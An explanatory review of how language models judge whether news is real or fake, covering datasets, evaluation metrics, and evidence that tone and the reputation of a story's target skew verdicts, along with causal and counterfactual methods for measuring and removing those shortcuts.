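# Sentiment and target-prior shortcuts in language models' judgements of news, and counterfactual methods for removing them

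## How language models judge news, and how their errors are measured

Automated fake news detection is the use of software to decide whether a news item is true or false. Much recent work uses large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are trained on very large collections of text to predict the next word. The model reads an article or a single claim and answers "real" or "fake", which is called a veracity judgement. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, say that millions of people already rely on chatbots for such checks. The judgement should depend on the facts that the item asserts, but it can also depend on how angry the item sounds and whom it concerns. A reader can't tell from a one-word answer which of these influenced it.

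### From prompt to verdict

The simplest detector is a prompt. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, put the question "Is this news article fake or real?", demanded a one-word answer and pasted in the article. A language model responds to any prompt by giving each word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it fits as the next word. Tahmasebi and colleagues took the scores of just two words, "fake" and "real", and turned them into probabilities with the softmax function:

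$$p(\text{fake}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{fake}}}}{e^{z_{\text{fake}}} + e^{z_{\text{real}}}}$$

Here $z$ is a logit, and the probability of "real" is one minus the probability of "fake". Both probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "fake" and 1.5 for "real". The probability of "fake" is then 0.62, and the verdict is fake. If a change of wording lowers the "fake" logit by 0.6, the probability drops to 0.48 and the verdict becomes real. The calculation is the same whether a wrong date or an angry adjective changed the logit.

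Researchers can also use the word the model writes instead of its probabilities. In *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) gave six models statements, each with its speaker's job title, and told them to reply only TRUE or FALSE. Models do not always comply, and for one of the six, Phi-4 14B, the experimenters had to drop 7.18% of the statements because at least one reply to each was neither word.

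In a zero-shot test, the model receives only the prompt. *The Paradigm Shift* (2026), a survey of detectors that read images as well as text, classes such methods as "parameter-frozen" because the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, don't change. In fine-tuning, the researcher shows the model labelled articles and adjusts its parameters until the right word becomes more probable. The gain can be large. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, and it reached a macro-F1 score (explained below) of 87.40 out of 100 on political articles, while the much larger GPT-3.5 scored 69.61 zero-shot. Both models are long out of date, so the figures only illustrate the gap.

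A detector may also use evidence. Retrieval-augmented systems search the web or a database and add what they find to the prompt. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists these among current designs, along with agentic pipelines in which the model browses and calls tools over several steps. Evidence can matter more than the choice of model. DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models on claims that the American fact-checking website PolitiFact had rated on a six-level scale. Standard models without evidence reached a macro-F1 of roughly 10 to 30, while GPT-4o with nine summaries of fact-checking articles reached 90. The score of 90 overstates how much GPT-4o worked out itself, because a good part of the task was to find a label and copy it. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's own verdict, and the search included the right summary among the nine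 98% of the time.

A choice between "real" and "fake" is sometimes too narrow, so some tests allow a third answer. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims and let them decline to give a verdict. GPT-4o had the best accuracy, 73.31%, and declined to judge 43.02% of the claims. The accuracy figure must cover only the claims it judged, because the two percentages add up to more than 100. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) added the label "ambiguous" and supplied evidence from different dates. When the evidence stopped three days before the event, human reviewers marked 3,698 of 4,392 claims as ambiguous. If a prompt allows only "real" or "fake", the model has to guess on such claims, and tone or a familiar name probably influences its answer most when it is guessing.

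### What "fake" means in the datasets

Four datasets recur in this research. Their names can be confusing because one is called PolitiFact, after the website, and another, LIAR, comes from the same website.

The PolitiFact dataset is one of the two parts of FakeNewsNet, which Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues assembled from fact-checkers' findings (*FakeNewsNet*, 2018). It originally contained 432 fake and 624 real articles on politics. *Yesterday's News* (2024) notes in its survey of misinformation datasets that an article takes its label from one claim made within it. The rest of the article may contain sentences that nobody checked.

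GossipCop, the other half, covers celebrity news. The GossipCop website rated stories from 0 to 10, and Shu and colleagues labelled every story under 5 as fake. Almost 90% of the site's stories scored under 5, which left few real ones, so they labelled all articles from the entertainment outlet E! Online as real. This gave 5,323 fake articles and 16,817 real ones. Because the real articles come from E! Online, a detector could do well by recognising that outlet's house style.

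In LUN (Labeled Unreliable News), an article's label depends only on its outlet. Rashkin, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Truth of Varying Shades*, drew trusted articles from Gigaword, an archive of news agency and newspaper text, and unreliable ones from seven sites that publish satire, hoaxes or propaganda. An accurate report published by a propaganda site therefore counts as fake. The classifier they trained on these labels seems to have learned partly to recognise outlets. When sorting articles into trusted news, satire, hoax and propaganda, it scored 91 on outlets it had seen in training but only 65 on new ones.

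LIAR consists of short statements, not articles. Wang (2017) collected 12,836 of them in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, along with each speaker's name, job and party. The statements average about 18 words and mostly date from 2007 to 2016. A PolitiFact editor had rated each one on six levels from "pants on fire" to "true". Studies that use two labels merge the six levels. *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection* (2025) counts "true", "mostly true" and "half true" as real and the other three as fake. Under that rule, a model that calls a half-true statement fake has made an error, which seems harsh. Chalehchaleh and colleagues kept only statements with a usable job title, which left 4,805 true and 3,438 false statements, or 8,243 in total.

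For the other three datasets, the experiments on tone use smaller versions that Wu and colleagues prepared, with equal numbers of real and fake articles. The test sets are the newest fifth of PolitiFact, the newest fifth of GossipCop and a random fifth of LUN.

| Dataset | One item | Source of the label | Items in the split | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | political article | fact-checkers' verdict on a claim | 450 | 90 |
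| GossipCop | celebrity article | low rating (fake) or E! Online (real) | 7,916 | 1,584 |
| LUN | news article | the outlet | 7,500 | 1,500 |
| LIAR | short statement | PolitiFact editor | 12,836 | 1,283 |

With only 90 articles, 45 per label, a single article changes the measured share of fake items caught by 2.2 percentage points. If the true share is 80%, chance alone can shift the measured share by about 12 points in either direction, compared with about 3 points on GossipCop.

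*A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) examined 36 datasets of claims and 9 of paragraphs for keywords and dates that predict the label. A detector that has learned such a pattern can score well without judging whether the text is true.

### Answers that a model may remember

Nearly everything in these four datasets dates from 2018 or earlier, and the training text of current models runs to 2023 or later. That text may therefore include the story, the fact-check or the dataset itself. Xu and colleagues think it likely that modern models were trained on both LIAR and FakeNewsNet. However, exposure to a dataset does not ensure that a model will label it correctly. *DCR* (2025), a method for scoring such contamination, gave Qwen2.5-7B a contamination score of 57.0% on LIAR2, a successor to LIAR. Yet even the models that the experimenters deliberately exposed to the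 test data got only about 45 to 50% of LIAR2's six-way labels right.

Language models may judge older news more accurately because they remember it from training. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o judged 70.07% of items from before 2024 correctly and 48.74% of items from after its training data ended. The newer items may also be harder, so this drop alone is weak evidence that memory helps. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), He, Cheng and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause by having six models write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then comparing the evidence in it with the evidence human fact-checkers had used. On claims where the two matched well, macro-F1 was up to 11.34 points higher than on the rest. Testing models on new claims only partly solves the problem, since between 17% and 29% of claims published in the last quarter of 2025 still counted as potentially contaminated,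 often because older public facts were enough to settle them.

Memorisation can distort experiments on tone in two ways. If a model has memorised a story, its verdict may stay the same however the text is rewritten, and the experiment then understates how much tone would affect verdicts on unfamiliar news. Rewriting can also prevent the model from recognising a story, and if the verdict changes for that reason, the change looks like an effect of tone.

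### Changing one feature of a text

Sentiment is the overall emotional tone of a text, which researchers usually label positive, negative or neutral. The target is the person, organisation or topic that the text is about, and the speaker is whoever makes the claim. To test whether one of these affects a model's verdict, an experimenter makes a counterfactual variant, which is a copy of the text in which one feature changes and the rest is meant to stay the same. In the invented example below, Mayor Lang is the target and Councillor Reed is the speaker.

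| Variant | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Councillor Ann Reed revealed on Tuesday that Mayor Peter Lang quietly spent two million dollars of the flood fund on a new office. |
| Angry | Disgraceful! Mayor Peter Lang quietly spent two million dollars of the flood fund on a new office, Councillor Ann Reed revealed on Tuesday. |
| Neutral | Councillor Ann Reed said on Tuesday that Mayor Peter Lang spent two million dollars of the flood fund on a new office. |
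| Name changed | Councillor Ann Reed revealed on Tuesday that Mayor David Moss quietly spent two million dollars of the flood fund on a new office. |

It is hard to change one feature of a statement and keep the rest the same. The neutral version drops the word "quietly", which sets a tone but arguably also asserts that the mayor did not announce the spending. Changing the name raises a deeper difficulty because, unlike a change of tone, it can change the correct answer. If Lang spent the money and Moss did not, the original is true and the variant false, and a well-informed model *should* give different verdicts. Changing the speaker is safer in this respect, because whether Lang spent the money does not depend on who says so.

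### Counting the errors

Suppose a model judges ten articles, five real and five fake, and then judges an angry variant of each. The results are again invented.

| Article | Correct label | Verdict on original | Verdict on angry variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | real | real | real |
| 2 | real | real | fake |
| 3 | real | real | real |
| 4 | real | real | fake |
| 5 | real | fake | fake |
| 6 | fake | fake | fake |
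| 7 | fake | fake | fake |
| 8 | fake | fake | fake |
| 9 | fake | real | fake |
| 10 | fake | real | real |

Recall is the share of items with a given label that the model gets right. On the originals, recall is 80% for real articles (4 out of 5) and 60% for fake ones (3 out of 5). The recall gap is the first figure minus the second, or 20 percentage points. Its sign shows which way the model leans, and here the model calls articles real too readily. On the angry variants, recall is 40% for real articles and 80% for fake ones, so the gap is minus 40 points and the model now leans towards "fake". Some studies report RStd, the standard deviation of recall across labels, which with two labels is half the size of the gap.

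Precision looks at the same verdicts from the other side: of the items that the model called real, how many were? On the originals it said "real" six times and was right four times, which gives 67%. The F1 score of a label combines its precision $P$ and recall $R$ as

$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

and comes to 73 for "real" and, by the same calculation, 67 for "fake". Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, here 70. It gives both labels equal weight however many items each has, and it punishes a model that relies on one answer. A model that called all ten articles real would have an accuracy of 50% and a macro-F1 of only 33.

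None of these scores shows how many verdicts changed. Accuracy goes from seven correct originals to six correct variants, a loss of one article, while three verdicts are different: articles 2 and 4 went wrong, and article 9 came right. The flip rate counts all three. For $N$ items, with $\hat{y}_i$ the verdict on one variant of item $i$ and $\hat{y}'_i$ the verdict on the other, Chalehchaleh and colleagues define it as

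$$FR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \neq \hat{y}'_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 if they agree. Here it is 30%. Tahmasebi and colleagues also record the direction of each flip, in a notation that gives the correct label, the first verdict and then the second. Articles 2 and 4 are RR→F and article 9 is FR→F. All three moved towards "fake", which suggests a systematic effect of the angry tone and not mere instability, although three flips would prove little in a real experiment.

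A flip rate also needs a baseline, because chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce "true" on one run and "false" on the next. Chalehchaleh and colleagues kept each model's default settings and averaged over five runs, which makes the flip rate more stable but still includes some chance flips. Tahmasebi and colleagues removed this source of noise from their zero-shot tests by having the model always choose its most probable word.

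Researchers can use these measures to look for two faults. A model takes the sentiment shortcut when a text's tone changes the model's verdict even though the facts asserted stay the same. It takes the target-prior shortcut when it relies on a belief or attitude about the target, learned in training, instead of assessing the specific claim.

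## Why tone and reputation enter the verdict

People who invent news tend to write in certain ways and about certain people, so an angry adjective or a famous name can help predict whether a claim is false, even though neither makes it false. A language model learns by finding predictive patterns, so it learns these too. Whether it should ignore them is a difficult question.

### A causal graph of a news item

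A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. An item is true when what it asserts matches what happened, so only two arrows point to veracity: one from the claim and one from events in the world. The author chooses the claim and also the tone. Someone who invents stories to attract clicks will often choose a false claim and an excited tone together, which gives this chain:

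$$\text{tone} \leftarrow \text{author} \rightarrow \text{claim} \rightarrow \text{veracity} \leftarrow \text{events}$$

Tone does not affect whether a news item is true, so a false item rewritten more calmly is still false. Tone is still informative because it can be a clue to who wrote the item, and therefore to whether the claim is true. The author is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate even though neither causes the other. In *Deconfounded Reasoning for Multimodal Fake News Detection via Causal Intervention*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) draw a related causal graph for social media posts, but they treat the wording itself as the confounder. Their example is the phrase "stunning scandal", which is associated with fake news but does not make a post fake.

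The target is more complicated, because its name is part of the claim but its reputation is not. If hoaxers often write about Mayor Lang, his name predicts "fake" regardless of what he did with the flood fund. *Generalizing to the Future* (Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) separates two routes in its graph, with one arrow running from the names straight to veracity and another passing through the content of the whole post.

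The way researchers collect data can also create a link between the label and a cue. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) use the term "selection" for cases where an item enters the dataset only if it meets a condition that depends on both. GossipCop has this problem because most of its real articles come from a single outlet.

Veitch and colleagues also define what it would mean for a detector to ignore a cue. Let $X(z)$ be the counterfactual variant of a text with tone $z$. A detector $f$ is counterfactually invariant to tone if, for any two tones $z$ and $z'$,

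$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

Changing the tone and comparing the verdicts is therefore what the survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls an invariance test. The survey pairs it with the sensitivity test, which makes the smallest change that reverses the correct label and checks that the verdict reverses too. A detector needs to pass both, since one that called every article real would pass any invariance test.

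### How training teaches the link

Fine-tuning strengthens whatever features of the text reduce errors on the labelled articles, and a label does not show *why* an article is fake. To test how easily detectors come to rely on tone, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, had Llama 3 8B rewrite items from 16 datasets in a positive or negative tone, so that each tone matched one label in training and the opposite label in the test. The average accuracy of a detector built on DeBERTa, a small language model, fell from 80.2% to 19.2%, far enough below chance to show that it mostly relied on tone. Its accuracy on two sentiment classification datasets also rose by up to 26.7%, though it had not been trained to classify sentiment. The link between tone and label was much stronger than in ordinary news, so the experiment shows that detectors can learn this shortcut, but not how much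 they usually rely on it.

A zero-shot model has had no such training, but its pretraining text contains similar patterns. A model can predict the next word more easily if it can infer what kind of source wrote the text. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group truthful sources by features their texts share, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and calls such a group a persona.

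Their evidence comes from Alpaca, an early chatbot model, and from small models trained on invented arithmetic. A simple classifier could predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful from its internal activity while it was still processing the question, with an F1 score of about 65. Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers raised how often it answered unrelated questions truthfully from 39% to 74%. In the arithmetic data, named "agents" gave right or wrong answers. The small models consistently extended an agent's truthfulness to an operation they had not seen it perform only if the training data included a group of agents that were truthful throughout.

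Joshi and colleagues leave open whether the features that define a persona are superficial. If a measured style is one of them, neutral wording would make a false article look to a model like the work of a truthful source. Extending their account from answering questions to judging news is plausible, but they did not test it.

Reputation could enter the verdict in a similar way. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on text in which random strings marked the useful passages. In later training, the models learned more from new text that carried the "useful" mark. The name of an outlet or a politician could presumably serve as such a mark.

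### What a tone is worth

Suppose that 60% of fake items and 20% of real items have an emotional tone, and that fake and real items are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an emotional item is fake is

$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{emotional}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

The same calculation gives 33% for a neutral item. Now suppose fake news writers learn of this and rewrite all their stories in a neutral tone, while real news stays the same.

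| Tone | Share of fake items | Share of real items | Probability of "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional, before | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Neutral, before | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| Emotional, after | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Neutral, after | 100% | 80% | 56% |

A neutral tone should now raise the probability of "fake" slightly, to 56%, but a model trained on the old news still estimates it at 33%. If the model judged by tone alone, its accuracy would drop from 70% to 40%, and it would miss every fake item.

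The example also shows that a detector can give unequal verdicts on emotional and neutral news without using tone. Before the rewriting, a perfect fact-checker who ignored tone would call 75% of emotional items fake and 33% of neutral ones, because those are the true shares. The only way to distinguish this fact-checker from a detector that relies on tone is to change the tone of the same item and see whether the verdict changes.

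### When a cue is evidence and when it is a shortcut

One objection is that using such cues is good reasoning. An editor is right to doubt a sensationally worded story from a habitual liar even before checking it. In the example, tone alone gave the right verdict 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Reputation can also be evidence. If Mayor Lang had already misused two public funds, the accusation about a third would be more believable.

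Tone and reputation are not spurious cues merely because they do not cause an item to be false. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of moonlight, which does not cause the tides but predicts them quite well because both depend on the phase of the moon. They reviewed 287 machine learning papers on "spurious" correlations, meaning those a model should not rely on, and found that only 4% used a causal definition. More papers objected that a correlation failed on new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%) or did social harm (28%). Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on what the model is for, and Veitch and colleagues likewise leave the decision to the analyst.

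For news, tone or reputation becomes a shortcut under any of four conditions.

The link between a target's reputation and whether news about it is true is unstable. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines restaurant reviews that usually praise pizza and complain about sushi. Other reviewers may have the opposite tastes, but "delicious" will still be a compliment. A target's reputation is like the pizza, because what it predicts can change. In Zhu and colleagues' data from the Chinese platform Weibo, for instance, 3% of posts naming Donald Trump were fake in 2010–2017, compared with 67% in 2018.

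An author can change an article's tone at will, and a chatbot can do it within seconds. Guo, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* that this makes detectors vulnerable if they treat emotion as a clue. A speaker's track record is much harder to fake, because a good one takes years of accurate statements to build.

**The cue overrides available evidence.** In the example, an emotional tone multiplies the odds of "fake" by 3 and a neutral tone halves them. Suppose the prompt also includes an official document that is 50 times as likely to exist if the item is true as if it is fake, whatever the item's tone. The probability of "fake" is then about 6% for the emotional version and 1% for the neutral one. Tone still counts, but if it comes close to changing the verdict, the model is giving it too much weight. *Spawrious*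 (2023), a test for image classifiers, similarly treats context as harmful when it alone triggers the label of an object that is missing from the picture.

**Relying on the cue leads to unequal treatment of people.** If false stories about an ethnic minority are common, a model that doubts every story about that minority may be more accurate overall, but it will also reject true reports of crimes against its members. There is some evidence of uneven treatment in a related task. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B rate news outlets from their homepages. All three rated reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable substantially more often than reliable outlets of the centre or left. The study used ratings from the company NewsGuard as its standard for reliability, so any slant in those ratings would affect the result.

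Tone fails the second condition wherever an author has a reason to deceive, as is usually the case in fake news. The case against using a speaker's track record is weaker, since it seems reasonable to let it set the starting odds as long as evidence about the specific claim can overturn them. Using a target's reputation is harder to defend, because it can shift within a year and the people harmed by an error may have done nothing to earn that reputation.

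Such cues are easiest to justify when there is no better evidence, the cue is visible and a person makes the final decision. If a newsroom can check only 50 of 1,000 items, emotional language may be a better way to choose them than chance. *FakeSpotter* (2026) is built along these lines. It uses a language model to score features of the wording, then combines the scores with a simple statistical formula whose weights are fixed and published. Unlike with a one-word verdict, a user can see how much each feature contributed and discount it. However, the tool withholds the source from the model because earlier work found that naming the source biases models' judgements of a text.

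Ignoring tone completely could also be a mistake. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that in many language tasks the correct label partly depends on the suspect feature, so a model should sometimes change its answer when that feature changes. The word "quietly" in the sentence about Mayor Lang is one such feature.

Ignoring tone would reduce a detector's accuracy more on some news than on others. In Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter, Wan and colleagues found much the same mix of sentiment in real and fake items, so tone would be almost useless there even if authors didn't manipulate it.

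### Why a text alone leaves room for priors

News articles rarely contain enough evidence to show whether they are true. The sentence about Mayor Lang does not show whether he spent the money. The city's accounts would, but a model that receives only the article can't check them. It can use what it learned about Lang in training, how plausible the story sounds and how the author wrote it. In Bayesian terms, the content of the article is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it barely changes the odds, and the verdict depends on the prior and on cues such as tone. Experiments with changed names suggest that models do use prior knowledge when the article lacks evidence.

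When Loru and colleagues gave the models only an outlet's web address, Gemini's F1 score was 0.78, compared with 0.85 when it had the homepage, and GPT-4o mini's was 0.77 instead of 0.79. The models could therefore achieve most of their homepage performance from memory. Memory should help less with individual articles, because a new claim has no reputation for a model to remember.

### Competing explanations for the lean towards neutral text

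Zaeem and colleagues had linked negative sentiment to fake news, so Tahmasebi and colleagues expected a positive tone to make articles look real and a negative tone to make them look fake. Instead, Llama 3.1 8B tended to call neutral versions real and emotional versions fake, whether the emotion was positive or negative.

Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest that tone affects models' verdicts because of journalistic norms. News agencies try to report neutrally, fake news often plays on emotions, and a model trained on both would learn the difference. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not test it. In the study by Loru and colleagues, Llama's reasons for rating outlets trustworthy included "neutral language", and all three models' reasons for rating outlets untrustworthy included "sensationalism". This is only weak support, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced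 its rating.

The experiments of Wan and colleagues make training labels the best-tested explanation, but their results apply to detectors trained on the task. The same rewritten items had little effect on zero-shot models. Llama 3 dropped from 58.8% to 52.6% and Mistral from 53.9% to 51.9%. Wan and colleagues conclude that large models rely less on superficial cues, which seems too generous because these models had never seen the artificial link between tone and label, and their accuracy was not far above chance to begin with. Labels may also reach zero-shot models indirectly, if the labelled datasets were in their training text.

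A third possibility is preference tuning, which trains a chatbot to give the kinds of responses that people or other models prefer. If raters like calm responses and dislike inflammatory ones, the model may learn to associate calm wording with correctness in general. There seems to be no direct test of this for news. Tahmasebi and colleagues used only the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, but Meta also released an untuned version, so a test would be fairly easy to run. If the untuned version showed the same bias, preference tuning could not be the main cause.

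Unfamiliar wording might also play a part. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the internal activity of ten models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers were almost perfect on simple, unaltered statements, but they got worse as typos, odd word order or translation made the text less like what the model had seen in training. Emotional rewrites may be unfamiliar in the same sense, although the study did not test tone. But difficulty telling true from false should cause errors in both directions, so it does not explain why emotional articles in particular look fake.

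### Looking inside the models

A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a direction in the space of these numbers can correspond to a feature of the text. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) identified one direction that runs from negative to positive sentiment. Removing it eliminated 76% of a model's advantage over chance in classifying film reviews. Removing it only at the commas eliminated 36%, which suggests that models collect the sentiment of a passage at neutral points in the text. These points include names. The representation of a target's name might therefore absorb the tone of the surrounding text, which would make the sentiment and target-prior shortcuts hard to separate inside the model.

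*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found a comparable direction for the truth of simple statements. If the directions for truth and sentiment overlapped, changing a claim's tone would make it look more or less true to the model. But an overlap with a single negative-to-positive direction would shift the verdicts on positive and negative articles in opposite directions, and Tahmasebi and colleagues found that both looked fake to models. Models may therefore represent emotional intensity along a separate direction. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that one direction may not capture everything models represent about sentiment.

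A truth direction would be harder to find in news articles than in simple statements. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that methods which search for a model's knowledge without labels tend to find whatever feature is most prominent, which in news could easily be tone. A more direct experiment, which nobody appears to have published, would remove the sentiment direction while a model judges neutral and emotional versions of the same articles, and check whether the verdicts move closer together.

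## What error statistics show about tone and targets

The easiest way to look for either shortcut is to study existing items without altering them. A researcher sorts the items by tone or by target, then compares how many in each group are fake or how often a model misjudges them. Such observational studies can cover thousands of items, but angry articles also differ from calm ones in ways other than tone.

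### How closely tone follows the truth

Negative items are fake somewhat more often than positive ones. Nokhbeh Zaeem, Li and Barber (2020), in *On Sentiment of Online Fake News*, compared tone and label in about 100,000 items from several datasets. They measured the link with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which looks at pairs made up of one true and one fake item with different tones. If the fake item is the more negative one in $C$ pairs and the more positive one in $D$ pairs, then

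$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Their values ranged from 0.037 to 0.475, so the fake item was more negative in 52% to 74% of such pairs. The lower figure is barely above the 50% expected by chance. The link was still highly statistically significant, because even a tiny difference is significant with this many items.

Other datasets show similarly modest gaps. Sitaula, Mohan and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility-based Fake News Detection*, analysed about 400 articles from PolitiFact and BuzzFeed. On average, 38% of the sentences in a fake article were negative, compared with 34% in a true one. Neutral sentences made up 28% of fake articles and 34% of true ones, and positive sentences were about equally common in both. The number of named authors was a much better clue, averaging 0.66 for fake articles and 1.97 for true ones. *Fake News Detection and Behavioral Analysis* (2023) examined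 COVID-19 items that were not neutral and counted 72% of the fake ones and 62% of the real ones as negative.

Emotional language in general may be a more consistent sign of misinformation than negative language. A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional argument and rhetoric in health misinformation than in factual information.

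Which emotion goes with falsehood depends on the dataset and the topic. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) reports more anger in fake news and more joy in true news. But in one dataset in *Mining Dual Emotion for Fake News Detection* (2019), joyful posts with joyful comments were more common among fake items. *Understanding How and by Whom COVID-19 Misinformation is Spread on Social Media* found both patterns within one subject. False posts about unproven remedies were often cheerful, such as one recommending hot baths as protection, while false posts about lockdowns and travel bans were very negative. A detector that learned from the lockdown posts to treat negative posts as fake would do badly on the posts about remedies.

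### How the link between a name and the truth changes

The names in a news item can have a much stronger but less stable link to its truth than its tone does. Zhu and colleagues calculated the share of fakes among Weibo posts that mentioned each of ten people, places and companies.

| Name | Fake share, 2010–2017 | Fake share, 2018 | Change in points | Posts in the two periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
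| Lionel Messi | 0% | 89% | +89 | 8 and 95 |
| Donald Trump | 3% | 67% | +64 | 29 and 144 |
| McDonald's | 54% | 100% | +46 | 24 and 53 |
| Huawei | 0% | 23% | +23 | 21 and 43 |
| Apple | 62% | 74% | +12 | 66 and 86 |
| Beijing | 51% | 32% | −19 | 543 and 197 |
| Jack Ma | 57% | 30% | −27 | 28 and 10 |
| Hong Kong | 73% | 27% | −46 | 212 and 59 |
| Samsung | 65% | 11% | −54 | 54 and 9 |
| Nanjing | 69% | 8% | −61 | 158 and 51 |

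The earlier figure for Trump is based on only 29 posts, one of which was fake. Still, the change is too large to be due to chance in such a small sample. The more common label switched between the two periods for seven of the ten names.

Suppose a detector gave every post the label that was more common in 2010–2017 for the name it mentions. It would be right about 61% of the time on posts from those years but about 39% of the time on posts from 2018, which is worse than chance. This is why Zhu and colleagues developed a method for removing the direct influence of names. Their detectors were small models trained on such posts, so the table shows what a detector could learn from that training and doesn't show how a chatbot would judge posts about Trump.

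### Measuring a model's lean

A researcher can find out whether a model uses such cues by sorting its errors instead of the data. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents the most developed version of this method. Stance detection means deciding whether a text's author favours, opposes or is neutral towards a target, not whether the text is true. Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70b, both now several generations old.

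Their basic measure is RStd, the standard deviation of recall across labels. With $K$ labels, recall $r_i$ for label $i$ and average recall $\bar{r}$,

$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i - \bar{r})^2}$$

With two labels, each recall is half the recall gap away from the average, one above it and one below. The formula then simplifies to

$$\text{RStd} = \frac{|r_1 - r_2|}{2}$$

RStd drops the sign of the gap, so it shows how strongly a model leans but not which way.

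Li and colleagues calculate RStd separately for positive, neutral and negative texts, then average the three values to get Bias-SSC (short for "sentiment-stance spurious correlations"). Bias-TPB ("target preference bias") is the corresponding average over targets. The same calculation works for veracity, for example with a hypothetical detector that judges 40 real and 40 fake articles of each tone.

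| Tone | Real articles called real | Fake articles called fake | Recall gap | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 24 (60%) | 32 (80%) | −20 | 10 |
| Neutral | 36 (90%) | 20 (50%) | +40 | 20 |
| Negative | 20 (50%) | 34 (85%) | −35 | 17.5 |
| All | 80 (67%) | 86 (72%) | −5 | 2.5 |

The average over the three tones is 15.8. When all the articles are pooled, the detector looks almost balanced, with an RStd of 2.5, because its lean towards "real" on neutral articles nearly cancels its lean towards "fake" on the others.

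However, Bias-SSC has a serious flaw, because it combines any effect of tone with a general preference for one label. A second detector that recognised 50% of real articles and 90% of fake ones, whatever their tone, would have an RStd of 20 in every row and therefore an average of 20. It would score worse than the first detector even though tone made no difference to its judgements. Bias-TPB has the same problem with targets.

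### The size of the lean in stance detection

The baseline results come from a plain prompt that describes the task. Sem16 and P-Stance consist of tweets, and VAST covers a wide range of topics.

| Dataset | Model | Bias-SSC | Bias-TPB | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sem16 | GPT-3.5 | 27.1 | 22.6 | 52.8 |
| Sem16 | LLaMA-2-70b | 17.8 | 17.6 | 60.1 |
| P-Stance | GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 5.4 | 81.6 |
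| P-Stance | LLaMA-2-70b | 23.4 | 9.1 | 79.9 |
| VAST | GPT-3.5 | 28.7 | 28.4 | 49.9 |
| VAST | LLaMA-2-70b | 16.9 | 7.8 | 68.4 |

For VAST, the Bias-TPB column contains the RStd of the whole dataset, not an average over targets. Comparing it with Bias-SSC therefore shows how much of Bias-SSC is a general lean. GPT-3.5 scored 28.4 on the whole dataset and 28.7 after sorting by tone, so its high Bias-SSC is little evidence that tone mattered. For LLaMA-2, sorting by tone raised the figure from 7.8 to 16.9, which suggests that its lean varied with tone. (Another table in the paper gives higher VAST figures for LLaMA-2, 23.9 and 17.8, but the detailed results match the lower ones used here.)

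If emotional language misleads the models, RStd should be higher for positive and negative texts than for neutral ones. That holds in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset. On Sem16, LLaMA-2 had an RStd of 23.7 for neutral tweets and 7.6 for negative ones.

Li and colleagues provide better evidence with a comparison that records the direction of the errors. Both models answered "favour" too often when a text was positive and "against" too often when it was negative. People could make the same mistake, since tone is a real but unreliable clue to stance. For example, "What a wonderful day, Mayor Lang has finally resigned" is cheerful but opposes Lang. In Sem16, positive tweets opposed their target more often than they supported it.

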